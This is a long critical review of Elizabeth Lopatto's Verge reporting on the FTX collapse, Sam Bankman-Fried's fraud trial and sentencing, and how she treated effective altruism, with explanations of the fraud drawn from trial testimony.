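# Elizabeth Lopatto's Verge coverage of Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX and effective altruism

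## The collapse of FTX and Lopatto's first reports

Elizabeth Lopatto, a reporter at the American technology news site The Verge, covered the failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, the trial of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in 2023, and the sentencings in 2024. Bankman-Fried was a famous backer of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. FTX financed the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that supported the movement's causes, including work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. When FTX failed, the movement became part of the news coverage of the fraud, including Lopatto's.

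Lopatto worked at Bloomberg before she joined The Verge as science editor in 2014. She writes about technology, money and human behavior, and her FTX coverage is much more about money and behavior than technology.

### How FTX failed

Bankman-Fried ran two businesses that he described as separate, a trading firm called Alameda Research and a crypto exchange called FTX. According to Wikipedia's article *Sam Bankman-Fried*, he founded Alameda in November 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay of the Centre for Effective Altruism, using money from the programmer Jaan Tallinn and the investor Luke Ding, and by 2021 he owned about 90 percent of it. He started FTX in the spring of 2019 and moved it from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021. Customers sent FTX dollars or cryptocurrency, traded there, and expected to get their balances back on request. By late 2022 it was the third- or fourth-largest crypto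 exchange by volume, depending on the source.

FTX's trouble became public on November 2, 2022, when the trade news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked balance sheet from Alameda, FTX's sister company. CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman-Fried* page describes the sheet as "mysteriously full" of a token called FTT. FTX had issued FTT, so the token's price depended heavily on confidence in FTX. Alameda had about $8 billion in liabilities, and FTT was its biggest asset. If traders lost faith in FTX, FTT would fall, Alameda's assets would shrink while its debts stayed the same, and whatever Alameda owed to FTX would become harder to repay. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, replied that the sheet left out $10 billion in assets, according to *Crypto collapse* on Amy Castor's crypto blog.

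On November 6 Changpeng Zhao, who ran the larger exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. It held a lot because it had invested early in FTX and had taken some of the token when it gave up its stake. FTT fell from $22 to $3.60 in two days, Economy Middle East reported, and customers withdrew about $6 billion from the exchange. Binance signed a letter of intent to buy FTX on November 8 and dropped the deal the next day, citing reports of mishandled customer funds and American investigations. The Conversation quoted Binance's tweet that the issues were "beyond our control or ability to help." FTX, its American arm and Alameda filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and Bankman-Fried stepped down. Bitcoin fell 22 percent over the week, according to ForkLog's *Week in review*.

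Estimates of the shortfall grew during the week from $6 billion to $8 billion to $10 billion. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, sued in December and put the loss at more than $8 billion in customer deposits (CFTC, 2022). An estimated one million customers and other investors were facing losses (*Timeline of FTX collapse*).

Most of this sequence explains when FTX failed, not why the money was missing. Lopatto's colleague Lawler (2022) gave The Verge's clearest early summary of the cause in *Feds charge former FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried with money laundering*. According to the government's account, as he reported it, Alameda could run an unlimited negative balance on FTX and so trade with customers' deposits. When crypto prices fell earlier in 2022 and Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back, the government alleged, Bankman-Fried had the firm repay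 them with FTX funds. If that is right, the money was missing months before the balance sheet leaked.

### Effective altruism and earning to give

People usually trace effective altruism to Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality," which applied utilitarianism to world hunger. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers at Oxford, later shaped the movement, according to *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Much of the movement's practical work is comparing charities, for example by how many lives each saves per dollar.

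Effective altruism gave rise to the career advice known as earning to give, which is to take highly paid work in order to donate much of the income. Princeton Political Review's *What Sam Bankman-Fried Never Understood* gives a blunter version, in which capable people should make as much as they can and then give it all away. The reasoning is roughly that a gifted student who becomes a doctor helps only the patients one doctor can see, but in finance might earn enough to pay for several doctors, or for something that does more good. If the student turned down the finance job, someone else would take it and probably keep the money.

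MacAskill made this case to Bankman-Fried in person. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023) opens with a moral philosopher meeting a brilliant maths student who wants to do the most good he can. The philosopher suggests that he become a banker. According to Vice, the two had met at a talk at MIT, while other accounts say MacAskill made the pitch at a lunch. Bankman-Fried interned at the trading firm Jane Street in 2013 and worked there after graduating. After leaving, he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill and Ord had founded, and then started Alameda.

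Expected value, which matters for Lopatto's later argument, is the average of a choice's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose someone can choose between a guaranteed $100 million and a 5 percent chance of $10 billion. The gamble has an expected value of $500 million, but 19 times out of 20 it leaves the gambler with nothing. Someone who wants the money for personal use would be foolish to gamble, since the first $100 million buys most of what money can buy. Someone who plans to give it away has less reason to refuse the gamble, because a donor's ten-billionth dollar can still help a stranger about as much as an earlier one. This arithmetic alone can therefore lead someone who is earning to give to take very large risks, at least while they are risking only their own money. If they risk other people's deposits, the calculation must also include those people's losses.

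### Risk as the motive

Lopatto's first long article on the collapse, *Sam Bankman-Fried oversaw FTX's meltdown, and the fallout is reaching DC* (2022), came out within days of the bankruptcy filing. Lopatto made one argument about Bankman-Fried and another about Washington, and effective altruism comes up in both.

Lopatto's first point is that Bankman-Fried loved risk throughout his career. He said he left Jane Street because he thought he should be making riskier decisions. Lopatto took this from a flattering profile that the venture capital firm Sequoia had commissioned and later deleted; its writer reported that he wanted extreme risk to maximize the expected value of his lifetime earnings. At Alameda he made his name by exploiting the gap between bitcoin prices in Asia and elsewhere, a trade he called "literally the sketchiest thing you can possibly do" on a podcast. An investor in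 FTX spoke of a "colossal risk appetite." On another podcast, Ellison complained that checking with a supervisor before a trade only added delays.

Lopatto then calls effective altruism "a sillier than usual form of utilitarianism" and says that in Bankman-Fried's case it was "window dressing," a justification for the risk he wanted anyway.

Lopatto's evidence for Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk is decent but uneven. The best item is a story from the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whose staff had recommended that FTX form a board and adopt rules for dealings with related companies. Someone at FTX answered with an obscenity. Dealings with a related company sank FTX, though Palihapitiya told the story after the fact and had an interest in looking prudent. The weakest item is a line from the Sequoia profile about FTX being built as "an advanced risk engine," which is not evidence of a taste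 for gambling, because a risk engine is the software an exchange uses to sell off a customer's position when the collateral runs low. Lawler described it in those terms a month later and noted that Bankman-Fried had advertised it to investors as a safety feature.

The step from Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk to "window dressing" is harder to support. Lopatto claims that the appetite came first, but the Sequoia line she quotes fits the opposite order just as well, with him calculating expected values and concluding that he should take risks. He would have made the same trades either way. His biography counts somewhat against her. MacAskill's pitch came before the career in finance, and one of Alameda's founders came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the movement was present well before the fortune. She does not mention MacAskill in the article. None of this shows that Bankman-Fried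 was sincere in 2022, and her reading may well be right about him by then, but she asserts it in two sentences without arguing for it.

### Lobbying and donations

The article also argues that Bankman-Fried's politics were good for business. He gave $500,000 to a Democratic Senate fund in 2021. In the 2022 election cycle he spent $38 million, mostly on Democrats, and his colleague Ryan Salame spent $20 million, mostly to help Republicans, so FTX would have allies in power whichever party won. Bankman-Fried was meanwhile pushing the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a bill that would have made the CFTC the main regulator of crypto exchanges. Parts of the industry feared that it would cripple decentralized finance, meaning trading through software with no company in the middle.

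Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told Lopatto that Bankman-Fried had been the "poster child for compliance" and that critics already thought the bill too friendly to FTX. Dante Disparte of the crypto company Circle denied that Bankman-Fried had been the industry's main representative in Washington. Lopatto agreed, writing that he was good at photo opportunities. An unnamed source told her that FTX's venture arm sometimes required the projects it backed to keep their own funds on FTX, and that money was now stuck there. Lopatto had doubts about the bill, and Fortune (2022) had already quoted a prediction that it would not pass before the new Congress, though a spokesperson for the Senate committee behind it said that talks were continuing.

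Lopatto defines effective altruism in this part. She writes that it suggests one can "buy goodness" by making a lot of money and donating to the right causes. She compares it to the sale of indulgences and calls it "a clown philosophy for clowns."

This is a rude but recognizable description of earning to give, but it leaves out most of effective altruism. The movement's distinctive claim is about how to tell which causes are the right ones, and a person on an ordinary salary can act on that. She also says that donating to both parties "flies in the face" of his effective altruism "shtick," but never says which principle it breaks. A donor who thought Congress could do a great deal of good might want friends in both parties for that reason. Her business explanation is simpler and the bill supports it, so her criticism of Bankman-Fried holds, even though she never really argues her point about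 the philosophy.

### Short posts

Most of what Lopatto published on FTX in these months was much shorter. The Verge ran a stream of brief items under the title *Crypto collapse*, to which Lawler, Lopatto and Peters contributed in mid-November 2022. Her posts usually had a joke for a headline, a link to another outlet's story, and a sentence or two of comment. When the lender BlockFi stopped client withdrawals, Lopatto noted that it had launched a new investment product three days before. When it began preparing for bankruptcy, she asked affected customers to write to her. She relayed news that the Justice Department wanted to know what Binance had seen in FTX's books during its few hours of due diligence. She also shared Vice's story about the company "therapist," George Lerner, who said he worked as a coach while also treating about 20 employees as patients, and who looked for dating options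 for staff in the Bahamas. She commented that a new job perk had just dropped.

The posts give readers a quick sense of the whole affair and link to the original reporting. Lopatto also used them to revisit some of her own guesses. In the Washington article she had doubted Bankman-Fried's claim that FTX made $350 million in profit in 2021, since he was "not a reliable narrator." A day later she posted that Reuters had found the figure to be $450 million, which was more than he had claimed.

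By December, Sottek, Kelly and Lopatto were posting to the stream. After The New York Times reported that prosecutors were looking into whether Bankman-Fried had manipulated the tokens Luna and Terra, Lopatto recalled writing in May 2022 that he had listed them with a good idea of how they would end. She joked that she had the gift of prophecy. The joke overstated her foresight, because listing a token while expecting it to fail is different from manipulating its price, and prosecutors were still only investigating whether he had done that.

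Lopatto wrote very little about the ethics of the affair in these posts. For instance, she linked to Bankman-Fried's messages to a Vox reporter and highlighted his regret at filing for bankruptcy and his admission that meetings with regulators were "PR," but she did not mention what he had written there about ethics.

### Statements and allegations

Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on December 12, 2022. The next day, as prosecutors and two regulators published their charges, Lopatto, Emma Roth and Makena Kelly wrote The Verge's *The many lies of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). They compared statements he had made to reporters, customers and Congress with the allegations in the CFTC's complaint.

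Bankman-Fried had said that he "wasn't running Alameda," but the CFTC alleged that he was a signatory on its bank accounts and had direct authority over its major trading and investment decisions. He had also said that he "didn't knowingly commingle funds." According to the CFTC, Alameda used customers' money to trade on other exchanges and make risky investments, and from the start FTX had told customers who wanted to deposit dollars to wire them to Alameda. FTX's internal ledger recorded those Alameda accounts under the label "fiat@ftx." A month earlier, in her November article on Washington, Lopatto had quoted as "a fun entry" a line about a hidden and poorly labeled "fiat@" account from the balance sheet Bankman-Fried sent to investors. The entry almost certainly referred to the same accounts, through which Alameda received customers' money.

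The reporters also contrasted FTX's terms of service, which promised not to lend out customers' assets, with the alleged use of those assets for private jets, luxury property and a Super Bowl commercial. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried had told Congress that, as a general principle, FTX kept customer assets separate from its own.

A complaint is one side's account, and the reporters mostly treat it that way in the text ("if it's right"), but the headline is worded less carefully. The allegations based on bank signatures and ledger entries were always going to be hard to explain away, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried eleven months later.

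The article does not mention effective altruism, Bankman-Fried's charitable giving, or the idea that he got rich in order to give. The closest it comes is a remark that his reputation as a "liberal do-gooder" rested largely on his gifts to Democrats and progressive groups. It then reports the prosecutors' charge that he made tens of millions of dollars in political donations with stolen customer money and disguised them as coming from rich associates.

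### Toward the trial

Lopatto kept posting through the winter as the case against Bankman-Fried grew. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced that Ellison and Gary Wang, a co-founder of FTX, had pleaded guilty on December 19. In the stream, which she and Lawler largely wrote in January and February 2023, Lopatto pointed to a Bloomberg history of Wang's friendship with Bankman-Fried and suggested that Wang might be the most important part of the government's case. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, also pleaded guilty at the end of February.

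Around the same time, Lopatto returned to effective altruism in a post of a few lines. She linked to a profile of Jane Street, called the firm "a hotbed for the effective altruism world," and quoted an explanation from The New York Times by MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. He said that effective altruists would not flourish in investment banking, but that Jane Street's "very nerdy, intellectual culture" suited them better. Lopatto had mocked the movement in November, but here she treats it as a social network with a favorite employer, which is more useful to readers than calling it silly. She did not ask what the connection had meant for FTX.

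None of Lopatto's known articles from that winter is primarily about effective altruism, though other writers were covering it at the time. The Verge's sister site Vox published *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), whose author had embraced the movement for much the same reasons as Bankman-Fried and was disturbed to see so much of himself in him. A week after the bankruptcy, Daily Nous asked whether moral philosophers had anything to learn from it. McBain wrote a long essay on the question for the New Statesman in September 2023. In the same period, Lopatto's writing on the movement consisted of a few sentences in a piece about lobbying and one post about a trading firm.

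Bankman-Fried spent the first part of 2023 at his parents' house in California on a $250 million bond. In early February, when prosecutors objected to his contacting a potential witness, Lopatto wondered whether the government had let him out just so that he would incriminate himself further. Neumeister (2023) reported in *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried jailed after judge revokes bail* that Judge Lewis Kaplan revoked his bail on August 11 and sent him to jail to await trial, because Kaplan was persuaded that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly tried to influence witnesses.

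## Reporting the 2023 trial

Bankman-Fried's trial began in New York on October 3, 2023, with jury selection. Lopatto queued outside the courthouse early that morning and covered the case until the verdict a month later. She wrote full reports on most of the important days and added short notes to *The trial and sentencing of FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried*, a running page by her, Roth and Lawler. In a note from the first day, she explained that Bankman-Fried had not been offered a plea deal because his lawyers said no when the government raised the subject.

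### The charges and the opening statements

Bankman-Fried faced seven counts. Two were for wire fraud (using electronic communications to cheat people out of money), one against FTX's customers and one against Alameda's lenders. The other five were for conspiracy to commit each of those two frauds, securities fraud against FTX's investors, commodities fraud against its customers, and money laundering. The Ringer (2023) put the possible sentence at more than 100 years.

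Prosecutors had to prove that Bankman-Fried knowingly deceived people, since losing customers' money is not in itself a crime. For the conspiracy counts, they also had to prove that he agreed with others to break the law. According to Fortune (2023), his lawyer Mark Cohen told the jury that Bankman-Fried had acted in good faith, that good faith is a legal defense to fraud, and that bad business decisions are not crimes. So most of the testimony was about what Bankman-Fried knew and when he knew it.

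The Verge's *Is Sam Bankman-Fried’s defense even trying to win?* (2023), Lopatto's report on the opening statements, already shows her way of working. Cohen compared FTX to a plane that its crew was building in flight, and mentioned that it had no chief risk officer when the crisis hit. Lopatto explained that a futures exchange can pay the winners of bets only if the losers pay up, so managing risk is a large part of the business. She then joked that she could imagine a party-loving founder forgetting to hire a risk officer, but Cohen had just described a math nerd who didn't party. It's a good joke, and she was right that Cohen had raised a damaging fact that the prosecution hadn't mentioned. But a founder who didn't party might still fail to hire a risk officer out of carelessness, which was more or less what Cohen was arguing.

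### The roommates and the code

Adam Yedidia, who lived with Bankman-Fried at MIT and in the Bahamas, testified with immunity because he feared that code he had written might have contributed to a crime. In 2021 he automated the processing of deposits that FTX customers wired to Alameda through an account called North Dimension, and introduced a bug that overstated what Alameda owed FTX. By the time he fixed it in June 2022, the error had reached $8 billion. After correcting it, he found that Alameda still owed $8 billion.

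On a padel tennis court, Yedidia asked Bankman-Fried about the debt, and Bankman-Fried told him that they had been "bulletproof" the year before but no longer were. In The Verge's *Was Sam Bankman-Fried’s bean bag chair a lie too?* (2023), Lopatto called Yedidia credible and even likeable. The defense had trouble with him. According to Blockworks' *Is Sam Bankman-Fried’s defense dropping the ball?*, the lawyers spent an hour trying to establish that Yedidia was only a developer, then asked him about user numbers, which he didn't know.

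Gary Wang, the other MIT roommate, explained how Alameda could spend money it didn't have. Normally, FTX's risk engine automatically liquidated, or sold off, the holdings of a customer whose collateral ran low.

Lopatto (2023) reported in *The FTX jury suffers through a code review* that on July 31, 2019, Singh, under Wang's supervision, added a column called "allow_negative" to FTX's account database and switched it on. This let Alameda keep withdrawing even when its balance fell below zero, without triggering liquidation, which no other customer could do. On the same day, Bankman-Fried tweeted that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's."

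In late 2019, Wang testified, Bankman-Fried told a trader that Alameda's withdrawals were fine as long as its negative balance stayed below FTX's total trading revenue. Then Wang found the balance at about minus $200 million when revenue was $150 million, so at least $50 million had to be customers' money. Bankman-Fried told him to count the value of FTT too. Later the debt exceeded the revenue and the FTT together. Alameda also kept hitting its credit limit, which Wang raised from a few hundred million dollars to $1 billion and eventually to $65 billion. Other market makers had limits of tens of millions at most. By 2022, Wang said, Alameda owed FTX about $11 billion, against FTX revenue of about $1.5 billion.

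FTX also advertised a fund to cover losses when liquidation failed, but made up the balance it published. The software multiplied the day's trading volume by a random number, divided by a billion, and added the result to the number already on the website. Molly White, in *The FTX Fraud Was in the Code*, put the random number at around 7,500, so a billion dollars of trading would add roughly 7,500 to the displayed total. White, a software engineer who writes a newsletter critical of crypto, covered the trial day by day, and her reports are useful for checking Lopatto's.

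Lopatto noticed a gap in Wang's evidence. Prosecutors had the code, with Singh's username on it, but no record of the conversations in which Bankman-Fried had supposedly asked for it. She argued that Bankman-Fried must have been involved anyway, since Wang was a programmer who didn't handle the money, and Ellison didn't yet run Alameda in 2019. This is a strong reply to a defense that blamed Ellison, but a weaker one to the possibility that Wang acted on his own. Lopatto admitted that she couldn't understand why Wang had taken such risks for 10 percent of Alameda.

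### Ellison's balance sheets

Lopatto opened The Verge's *Sam Bankman-Fried was a terrible boyfriend* (2023) by saying that none of her own former boyfriends had put her in charge of a "sin-eater hedge fund" while refusing her equity. The phrase fairly describes Alameda's role. In 2021, for example, someone exploited FTX's system while trading a token called MobileCoin, and FTX lost several hundred million dollars. Wang said Bankman-Fried moved the loss to Alameda because investors could see FTX's books but not Alameda's. Ellison testified that he made her chief executive of Alameda to separate the companies "optically."

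Ellison's evidence rested on spreadsheets. In the fall of 2021 Bankman-Fried wanted to put $3 billion into venture investments, and she estimated what would happen if Alameda's lenders demanded their money in a bad market. She put the chance that Alameda couldn't pay at 30 percent without the investments and 100 percent with them, even if Alameda drew on FTX customers' funds. She entered those funds in a row labeled "FTX borrows," at $1.8 billion in dollars and $1.5 billion in crypto. Lopatto called the math "pretty arbitrary" but saw that the label was the important part, because Ellison had shared the sheet with Bankman-Fried. Three weeks later Lopatto was less careful, praising the same model for matching "almost exactly" what happened and giving the investment as $2 billion.

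The lenders did demand their money in 2022, and Ellison confirmed the government's account that Bankman-Fried had her repay them with customers' funds. This left Alameda unable to safely show lenders its balance sheet, which listed the "FTX borrows" and $4.59 billion in loans to Bankman-Fried, Wang, Singh and others. Lopatto (2023) explained in *Alameda’s paper trail leads straight to Sam Bankman-Fried* that Ellison drew up seven alternatives. The version Bankman-Fried chose, dated June 19, omitted both items and listed some of the FTX money as long-term loans, although customers could withdraw it at any time. A lender would have thought Alameda much less exposed to a sudden demand for cash than it was.

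Alameda's assets were doubtful too. It had received 60 to 70 percent of the initial supply of FTT for free, and Ellison said Bankman-Fried told her to buy more whenever the price fell below a dollar. Alameda then reported its FTT and similar tokens to lenders at prices it could never have got if it had sold them all. Ellison put the total taken at about $14 billion. Witnesses gave different totals, partly because they were describing different dates.

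Ellison sent the false balance sheet to the crypto lender Genesis, and her contact there answered that he had just caught up with Bankman-Fried. Lopatto took this as a strong sign that Bankman-Fried knew what was in the balance sheet. The reply shows only that Bankman-Fried was talking to the lender that week. The metadata that prosecutors later used to connect him to several incriminating spreadsheets was better evidence.

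Lopatto's harshest report on the lawyers was *How is it still getting worse for Sam Bankman-Fried?* (The Verge, 2023), which covered Cohen's cross-examination of Ellison on October 12. Two jurors seemed to be asleep. Cohen would start a promising subject, such as Alameda's trouble keeping accountants, and drop it. He also walked into a trap when he asked Ellison what topics had come up at a staff meeting, which the prosecutor Danielle Sassoon had earlier asked her about without going into detail. His question allowed Sassoon to bring out that Ellison had confessed to the staff, with a recording to prove it.

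Other reporters also thought the cross-examination was poor. The Independent's *Sam Bankman-Fried's lawyer struggles in cross-examination of Caroline Ellison, govt's key witness* called it meandering. White, who worked from the transcript, wrote in *The FTX trial, day seven* of having expected something brutal. But White was generally less critical of the lawyers, suggesting that they might be struggling to find an innocent explanation because "no such explanation exists," and that their client was difficult. Lopatto raised the same possibilities, along with lack of talent. By the closing arguments, she had come to say that even the most talented lawyer would struggle with the case.

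Readers had been asking Lopatto why coverage of the trial favored the prosecution. She replied that the prosecution had a strong case and the defense had barely answered it. She also acknowledged that only the prosecution had presented witnesses up to then.

### Singh and the defense's best day

Nishad Singh testified on October 16 that he learned only in September 2022 that Alameda was using customers' money, and that he confronted Bankman-Fried about it on the balcony of their penthouse. Alameda owed FTX $13 billion and could repay $5 billion, which Singh said Bankman-Fried called being "a little short on deliverable." Singh also described $1.13 billion in endorsement deals and admitted backdating transactions to push FTX's 2021 revenue over $1 billion. In The Verge's *Sam Bankman-Fried was a bad friend, too* (2023), Lopatto writes that she spent much of her time watching Bankman-Fried's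 mother, Barbara Fried, who held her head in her hands while a family friend testified against her son. In *The FTX trial, day nine*, White admitted feeling "a little sorry" for Singh.

Lopatto's sympathy for Singh lasted a day. Cohen showed on cross-examination that Singh had borrowed $3.7 million from FTX in October 2022 to buy a house, a month after he says he learned of the missing money. In *Sam Bankman-Fried’s defense finally woke up* (The Verge, 2023), Lopatto wrote that this sounded like "classic embezzlement" and wondered how much of Singh's story was self-serving.

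She also set out an innocent explanation for Alameda's $65 billion credit line, more clearly than Cohen had. In August 2020 FTX had to liquidate an account and no market maker could take it over, because even Alameda had run out of collateral. FTX made other traders absorb the loss, which customers hate. With practically unlimited credit, Alameda could always take over such accounts and spare other traders the loss. Lopatto pointed out that Singh couldn't remember whether the credit line had grown at that time, and that the theory didn't excuse Bankman-Fried's public denials that Alameda had special privileges. But she still gave the explanation some weight, writing, "That's not nothing!" Her effort to explain it to readers suggests that she hadn't simply taken the prosecution's side.

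### Bankman-Fried on the stand

Judge Kaplan first heard Bankman-Fried testify on October 26 without the jury, because the two sides disagreed about what he could say about his lawyers' advice. Schwartz (2023) wrote in Fortune that prosecutors were "eviscerating" him. Lopatto predicted in her headline, on the page she shared with colleagues, that he would talk himself into jail. She also joked that his 288 auto-deleting Signal conversations were the least suspicious part of his defense.

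Yedidia testified that Bankman-Fried saw "all downside" in keeping messages that regulators might find, according to a court filing that HackerNoon republished. Prosecutors relied so heavily on his friends' memories because messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had been deleted. Lopatto had guessed early in the trial that the deletions wouldn't save him, because he had said so much in public.

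The jury heard Bankman-Fried the next day. In *The jury finally hears from Sam Bankman-Fried*, Lopatto (2023) found him clearer than at the hearing and accused him of two "obvious lies." He said "allow_negative" grew out of a software crisis in 2020, but jurors had seen the code from July 2019, which was a serious problem for him. He also said he chose the name Alameda Research to avoid attracting competitors, although he had once said on a podcast that the name made it easier to get a bank account. He may well have had both reasons, so "obvious lie" is too strong for the second claim.

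Bankman-Fried also denied knowing about the huge credit line. That made it hard for him to claim he had approved it to protect customers, the innocent explanation Lopatto had found ten days earlier. Lopatto didn't connect the two, but she called it peculiar that the head of a financial company would pay no attention to finances.

Sassoon cross-examined Bankman-Fried before the jury on October 30. When she asked whether he had made a specific claim, such as that FTX was safe, he would say he couldn't recall, and she would produce the quotation. The Verge's *Sam Bankman-Fried doesn’t recall* (2023) describes Sassoon as "a matador in kitten heels" and the jurors as frowning and exchanging looks. Lopatto's best observation is that the old statements did him less harm than his refusal to remember them.

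Fortune (2023) saw much less drama that day and called it a "slow-moving chess match," though it too noted that "I don't recall" was Bankman-Fried's favorite answer. White, in *The FTX trial, days 15–16*, found him "sullen and cagey" but noted that he had remembered details of his Jane Street training from a decade before. All three describe him as evasive, and Lopatto's claim that the questioning was brutal is a matter of taste. She left out one piece of evidence about intent. Weiss (2023), in *Prosecutors say a private message from Sam Bankman-Fried shows criminal intent*, described a private exchange with Singh in November 2022, in which Bankman-Fried said he was only comforting a friend in distress.

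The following day Bankman-Fried testified that he had heard of the "fiat@ftx" account in June 2022 but didn't learn what it was for until October. His employees had told him they were busy and that he should stop asking. In *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't ask where the $8 billion went*, Lopatto (2023) imagined her own staff telling her that several billion dollars had gone missing, and decided there would be a lot of shouting. The comparison illustrates the legal point that, although he could have lost $8 billion honestly, it is hard to believe he learned of an enormous debt to his own exchange and honestly didn't ask about it. On the stand, he had seemed to deny that Yedidia ever raised the debt with him, but he admitted it when Kaplan asked him directly.

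### The closing arguments and the verdict

In his closing argument on November 1, prosecutor Nicolas Roos put the events in order. In a Signal chat, Bankman-Fried had acknowledged an $8 billion gap, and four hours later he tweeted that FTX's assets were fine. In *Closing time for Sam Bankman-Fried*, Lopatto realized that this sequence was why the defense had kept jumping around in time. She dated the tweet to November 11, the day FTX went bankrupt, but that must be a slip, because her report on Wang dated it to November 7. The sequence is still some of the best evidence of intent in the case.

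Lopatto called the case lopsided and reduced Cohen's argument to the claim that his client was a "nice boy." She ended: "He brought excuses. The prosecution brought receipts." The jury seems to have agreed, and on November 2 it convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts. It had deliberated for a little over four hours according to Lopatto, or four and a half according to Fortune (2023).

Lopatto's report on the verdict, *Sam Bankman-Fried gambled on a trial and his parents lost*, is mostly about Joseph Bankman and Barbara Fried. She thought their son had refused to plead guilty because he loved to gamble and had a small chance of walking free, and that he had risked their reputations as well as his own life. This takes up her argument from November 2022 that risk was his real motive. But a defendant who faces decades in prison and has no deal on offer could prefer a trial even if he didn't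 love gambling. She also believed that the trial had dispelled any delusions his parents had about his innocence. If it did, his mother changed her mind again, because Fried (2026), in *Breaking My Silence*, still argued that FTX's new management had ignored balance sheets showing that the exchange was solvent.

Lopatto had first developed the theme of family and friends a week earlier, in *In the end, the FTX trial was about the friends screwed along the way*. She went through the people closest to Bankman-Fried and called the result a Greek tragedy, brought on by his arrogance. Fortune (2023) had also noted how much the prosecution exploited those friendships. Lopatto's version is moving, and she does mention the customers' losses first. But she lets Singh and Ellison off lightly by treating their felonies as damage done by Bankman-Fried's character. Singh wrote the code that put invented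 figures on FTX's website, and Ellison sent false accounts to lenders.

### Effective altruism in the trial reports

Lopatto wrote fourteen full reports between the opening statements and the verdict, not counting the one on the hearing without the jury. Two name effective altruism, and only one of those discusses utilitarianism. Both touch on charitable giving, as do two others, which mention that Joseph Bankman advised FTX's philanthropic arm and that Singh signed blank checks for Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group run by Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe. Pandemic prevention is a standard cause among effective altruists, but Lopatto treats the checks as part of the scandal over political donations. Two more reports repeat Bankman-Fried's hypothetical about betting the world on a coin flip but don't connect it to effective altruism.

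Lopatto's report on Ellison's second day of testimony is the one that discusses utilitarianism. Lopatto called Bankman-Fried an ambassador for effective altruism and asked how he reconciled its values with his lying. She attributed this to utilitarianism, citing Ellison's testimony that for him "the only moral rule that mattered would be maximal utility." Weiss (2023) also covered utilitarianism that day, putting it in the headline of a Fortune report.

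The testimony fits poorly with Lopatto's claim in November 2022 that the philosophy was "window dressing." Ellison had worked with Bankman-Fried for years and lived with him, and she said he used the principle to decide what he was allowed to do. He may have used it only to persuade his staff, and Ellison could hope for a lenient sentence. But Lopatto didn't return to the question, and after two paragraphs she moved on to the balance sheets.

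Her other discussion of effective altruism comes in the report on the friends, where she uses figures from Peter Easton, an accounting professor who testified for the prosecution. Easton had traced where the $11.3 billion missing in June 2022 went. About $413 million had gone to Paper Bird, a company Bankman-Fried wholly owned. The FTX Foundation's philanthropy and the donations to Guarding Against Pandemics together came to less than $40 million, or about a third of one percent of the missing money. Lopatto remarked that it is harder to lie with money than with words, and contrasted these figures with Bankman-Fried's promise to get rich in order to give the money away.

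This is much better evidence than she had in 2022, though it doesn't quite settle it. Easton was tracing the missing customer money, which may not have funded everything Bankman-Fried gave. Someone who is earning to give can also argue that investing now will let him donate more later, and much of the money went into investments, including the AI company Anthropic. Lopatto thought he made them to prove how smart he was, but that is a guess. She criticizes Bankman-Fried here for failing to do what he said he would, and doesn't criticize giving money away or the movement that encouraged him to do it.

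## The 2024 sentencing essays and what they say about effective altruism

Judge Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried on March 28, 2024, to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit just over $11 billion. Prosecutors had asked for 40 to 50 years, and the defense for no more than six and a half. Lopatto sat a few rows behind him and wrote an essay about the hearing for The Verge, *Sam Bankman-Fried is still gambling*. She wrote another in September, when Kaplan sentenced Ellison. Her trial reports had mostly explained how the fraud worked, but in these essays she tried to explain why two clever people had committed it. The first essay never names effective altruism, an obvious candidate explanation, and the second gives it one sentence.

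### What Bankman-Fried told the court

Bankman-Fried told Kaplan that he was sorry and had "failed everyone I cared about." He spoke of mistakes and denied tampering with witnesses. He also said FTX's bankruptcy estate had always had billions more than it needed to repay customers. Lopatto recognized this strategy from a document that prosecutors had entered into evidence, in which he listed blaming the bankruptcy lawyers among his options. She noted that he said nothing about the lenders, two of which had gone bankrupt, or the investors.

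His claim about repayment has held up better than her essay suggests, at least in dollars. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gives cumulative payouts of 105 percent on customers' allowed claims and 103 percent on allowed loan claims. But the estate values those claims at the prices of November 11, 2022, when bitcoin cost about $17,000, compared with about $70,000 when Lopatto wrote. A customer who left one bitcoin on FTX could therefore be repaid "in full" with about a quarter of a bitcoin.

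Kaplan gave him no credit for any of this. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Those figures add up to the amount of the forfeiture.

Kaplan also found that Bankman-Fried had committed perjury at his trial, and gave three examples. Bankman-Fried had testified that he didn't know Alameda was spending customers' money, that he first learned of its debt to FTX in October 2022, and that he didn't know Alameda would need more customer money to repay its lenders. The second claim was the easiest to check, because Yedidia had described talking to him about the debt months before that. The perjury finding supports Lopatto's general judgment of him as a witness, but neither of the two "obvious lies" she had accused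 him of during the trial was among Kaplan's examples.

### The coin flip

Ellison had testified that Bankman-Fried would flip a coin if tails destroyed the world and heads made it twice as good. The hearing came closest to effective altruism when Kaplan called his willingness to take that bet "a leitmotif" of the case.

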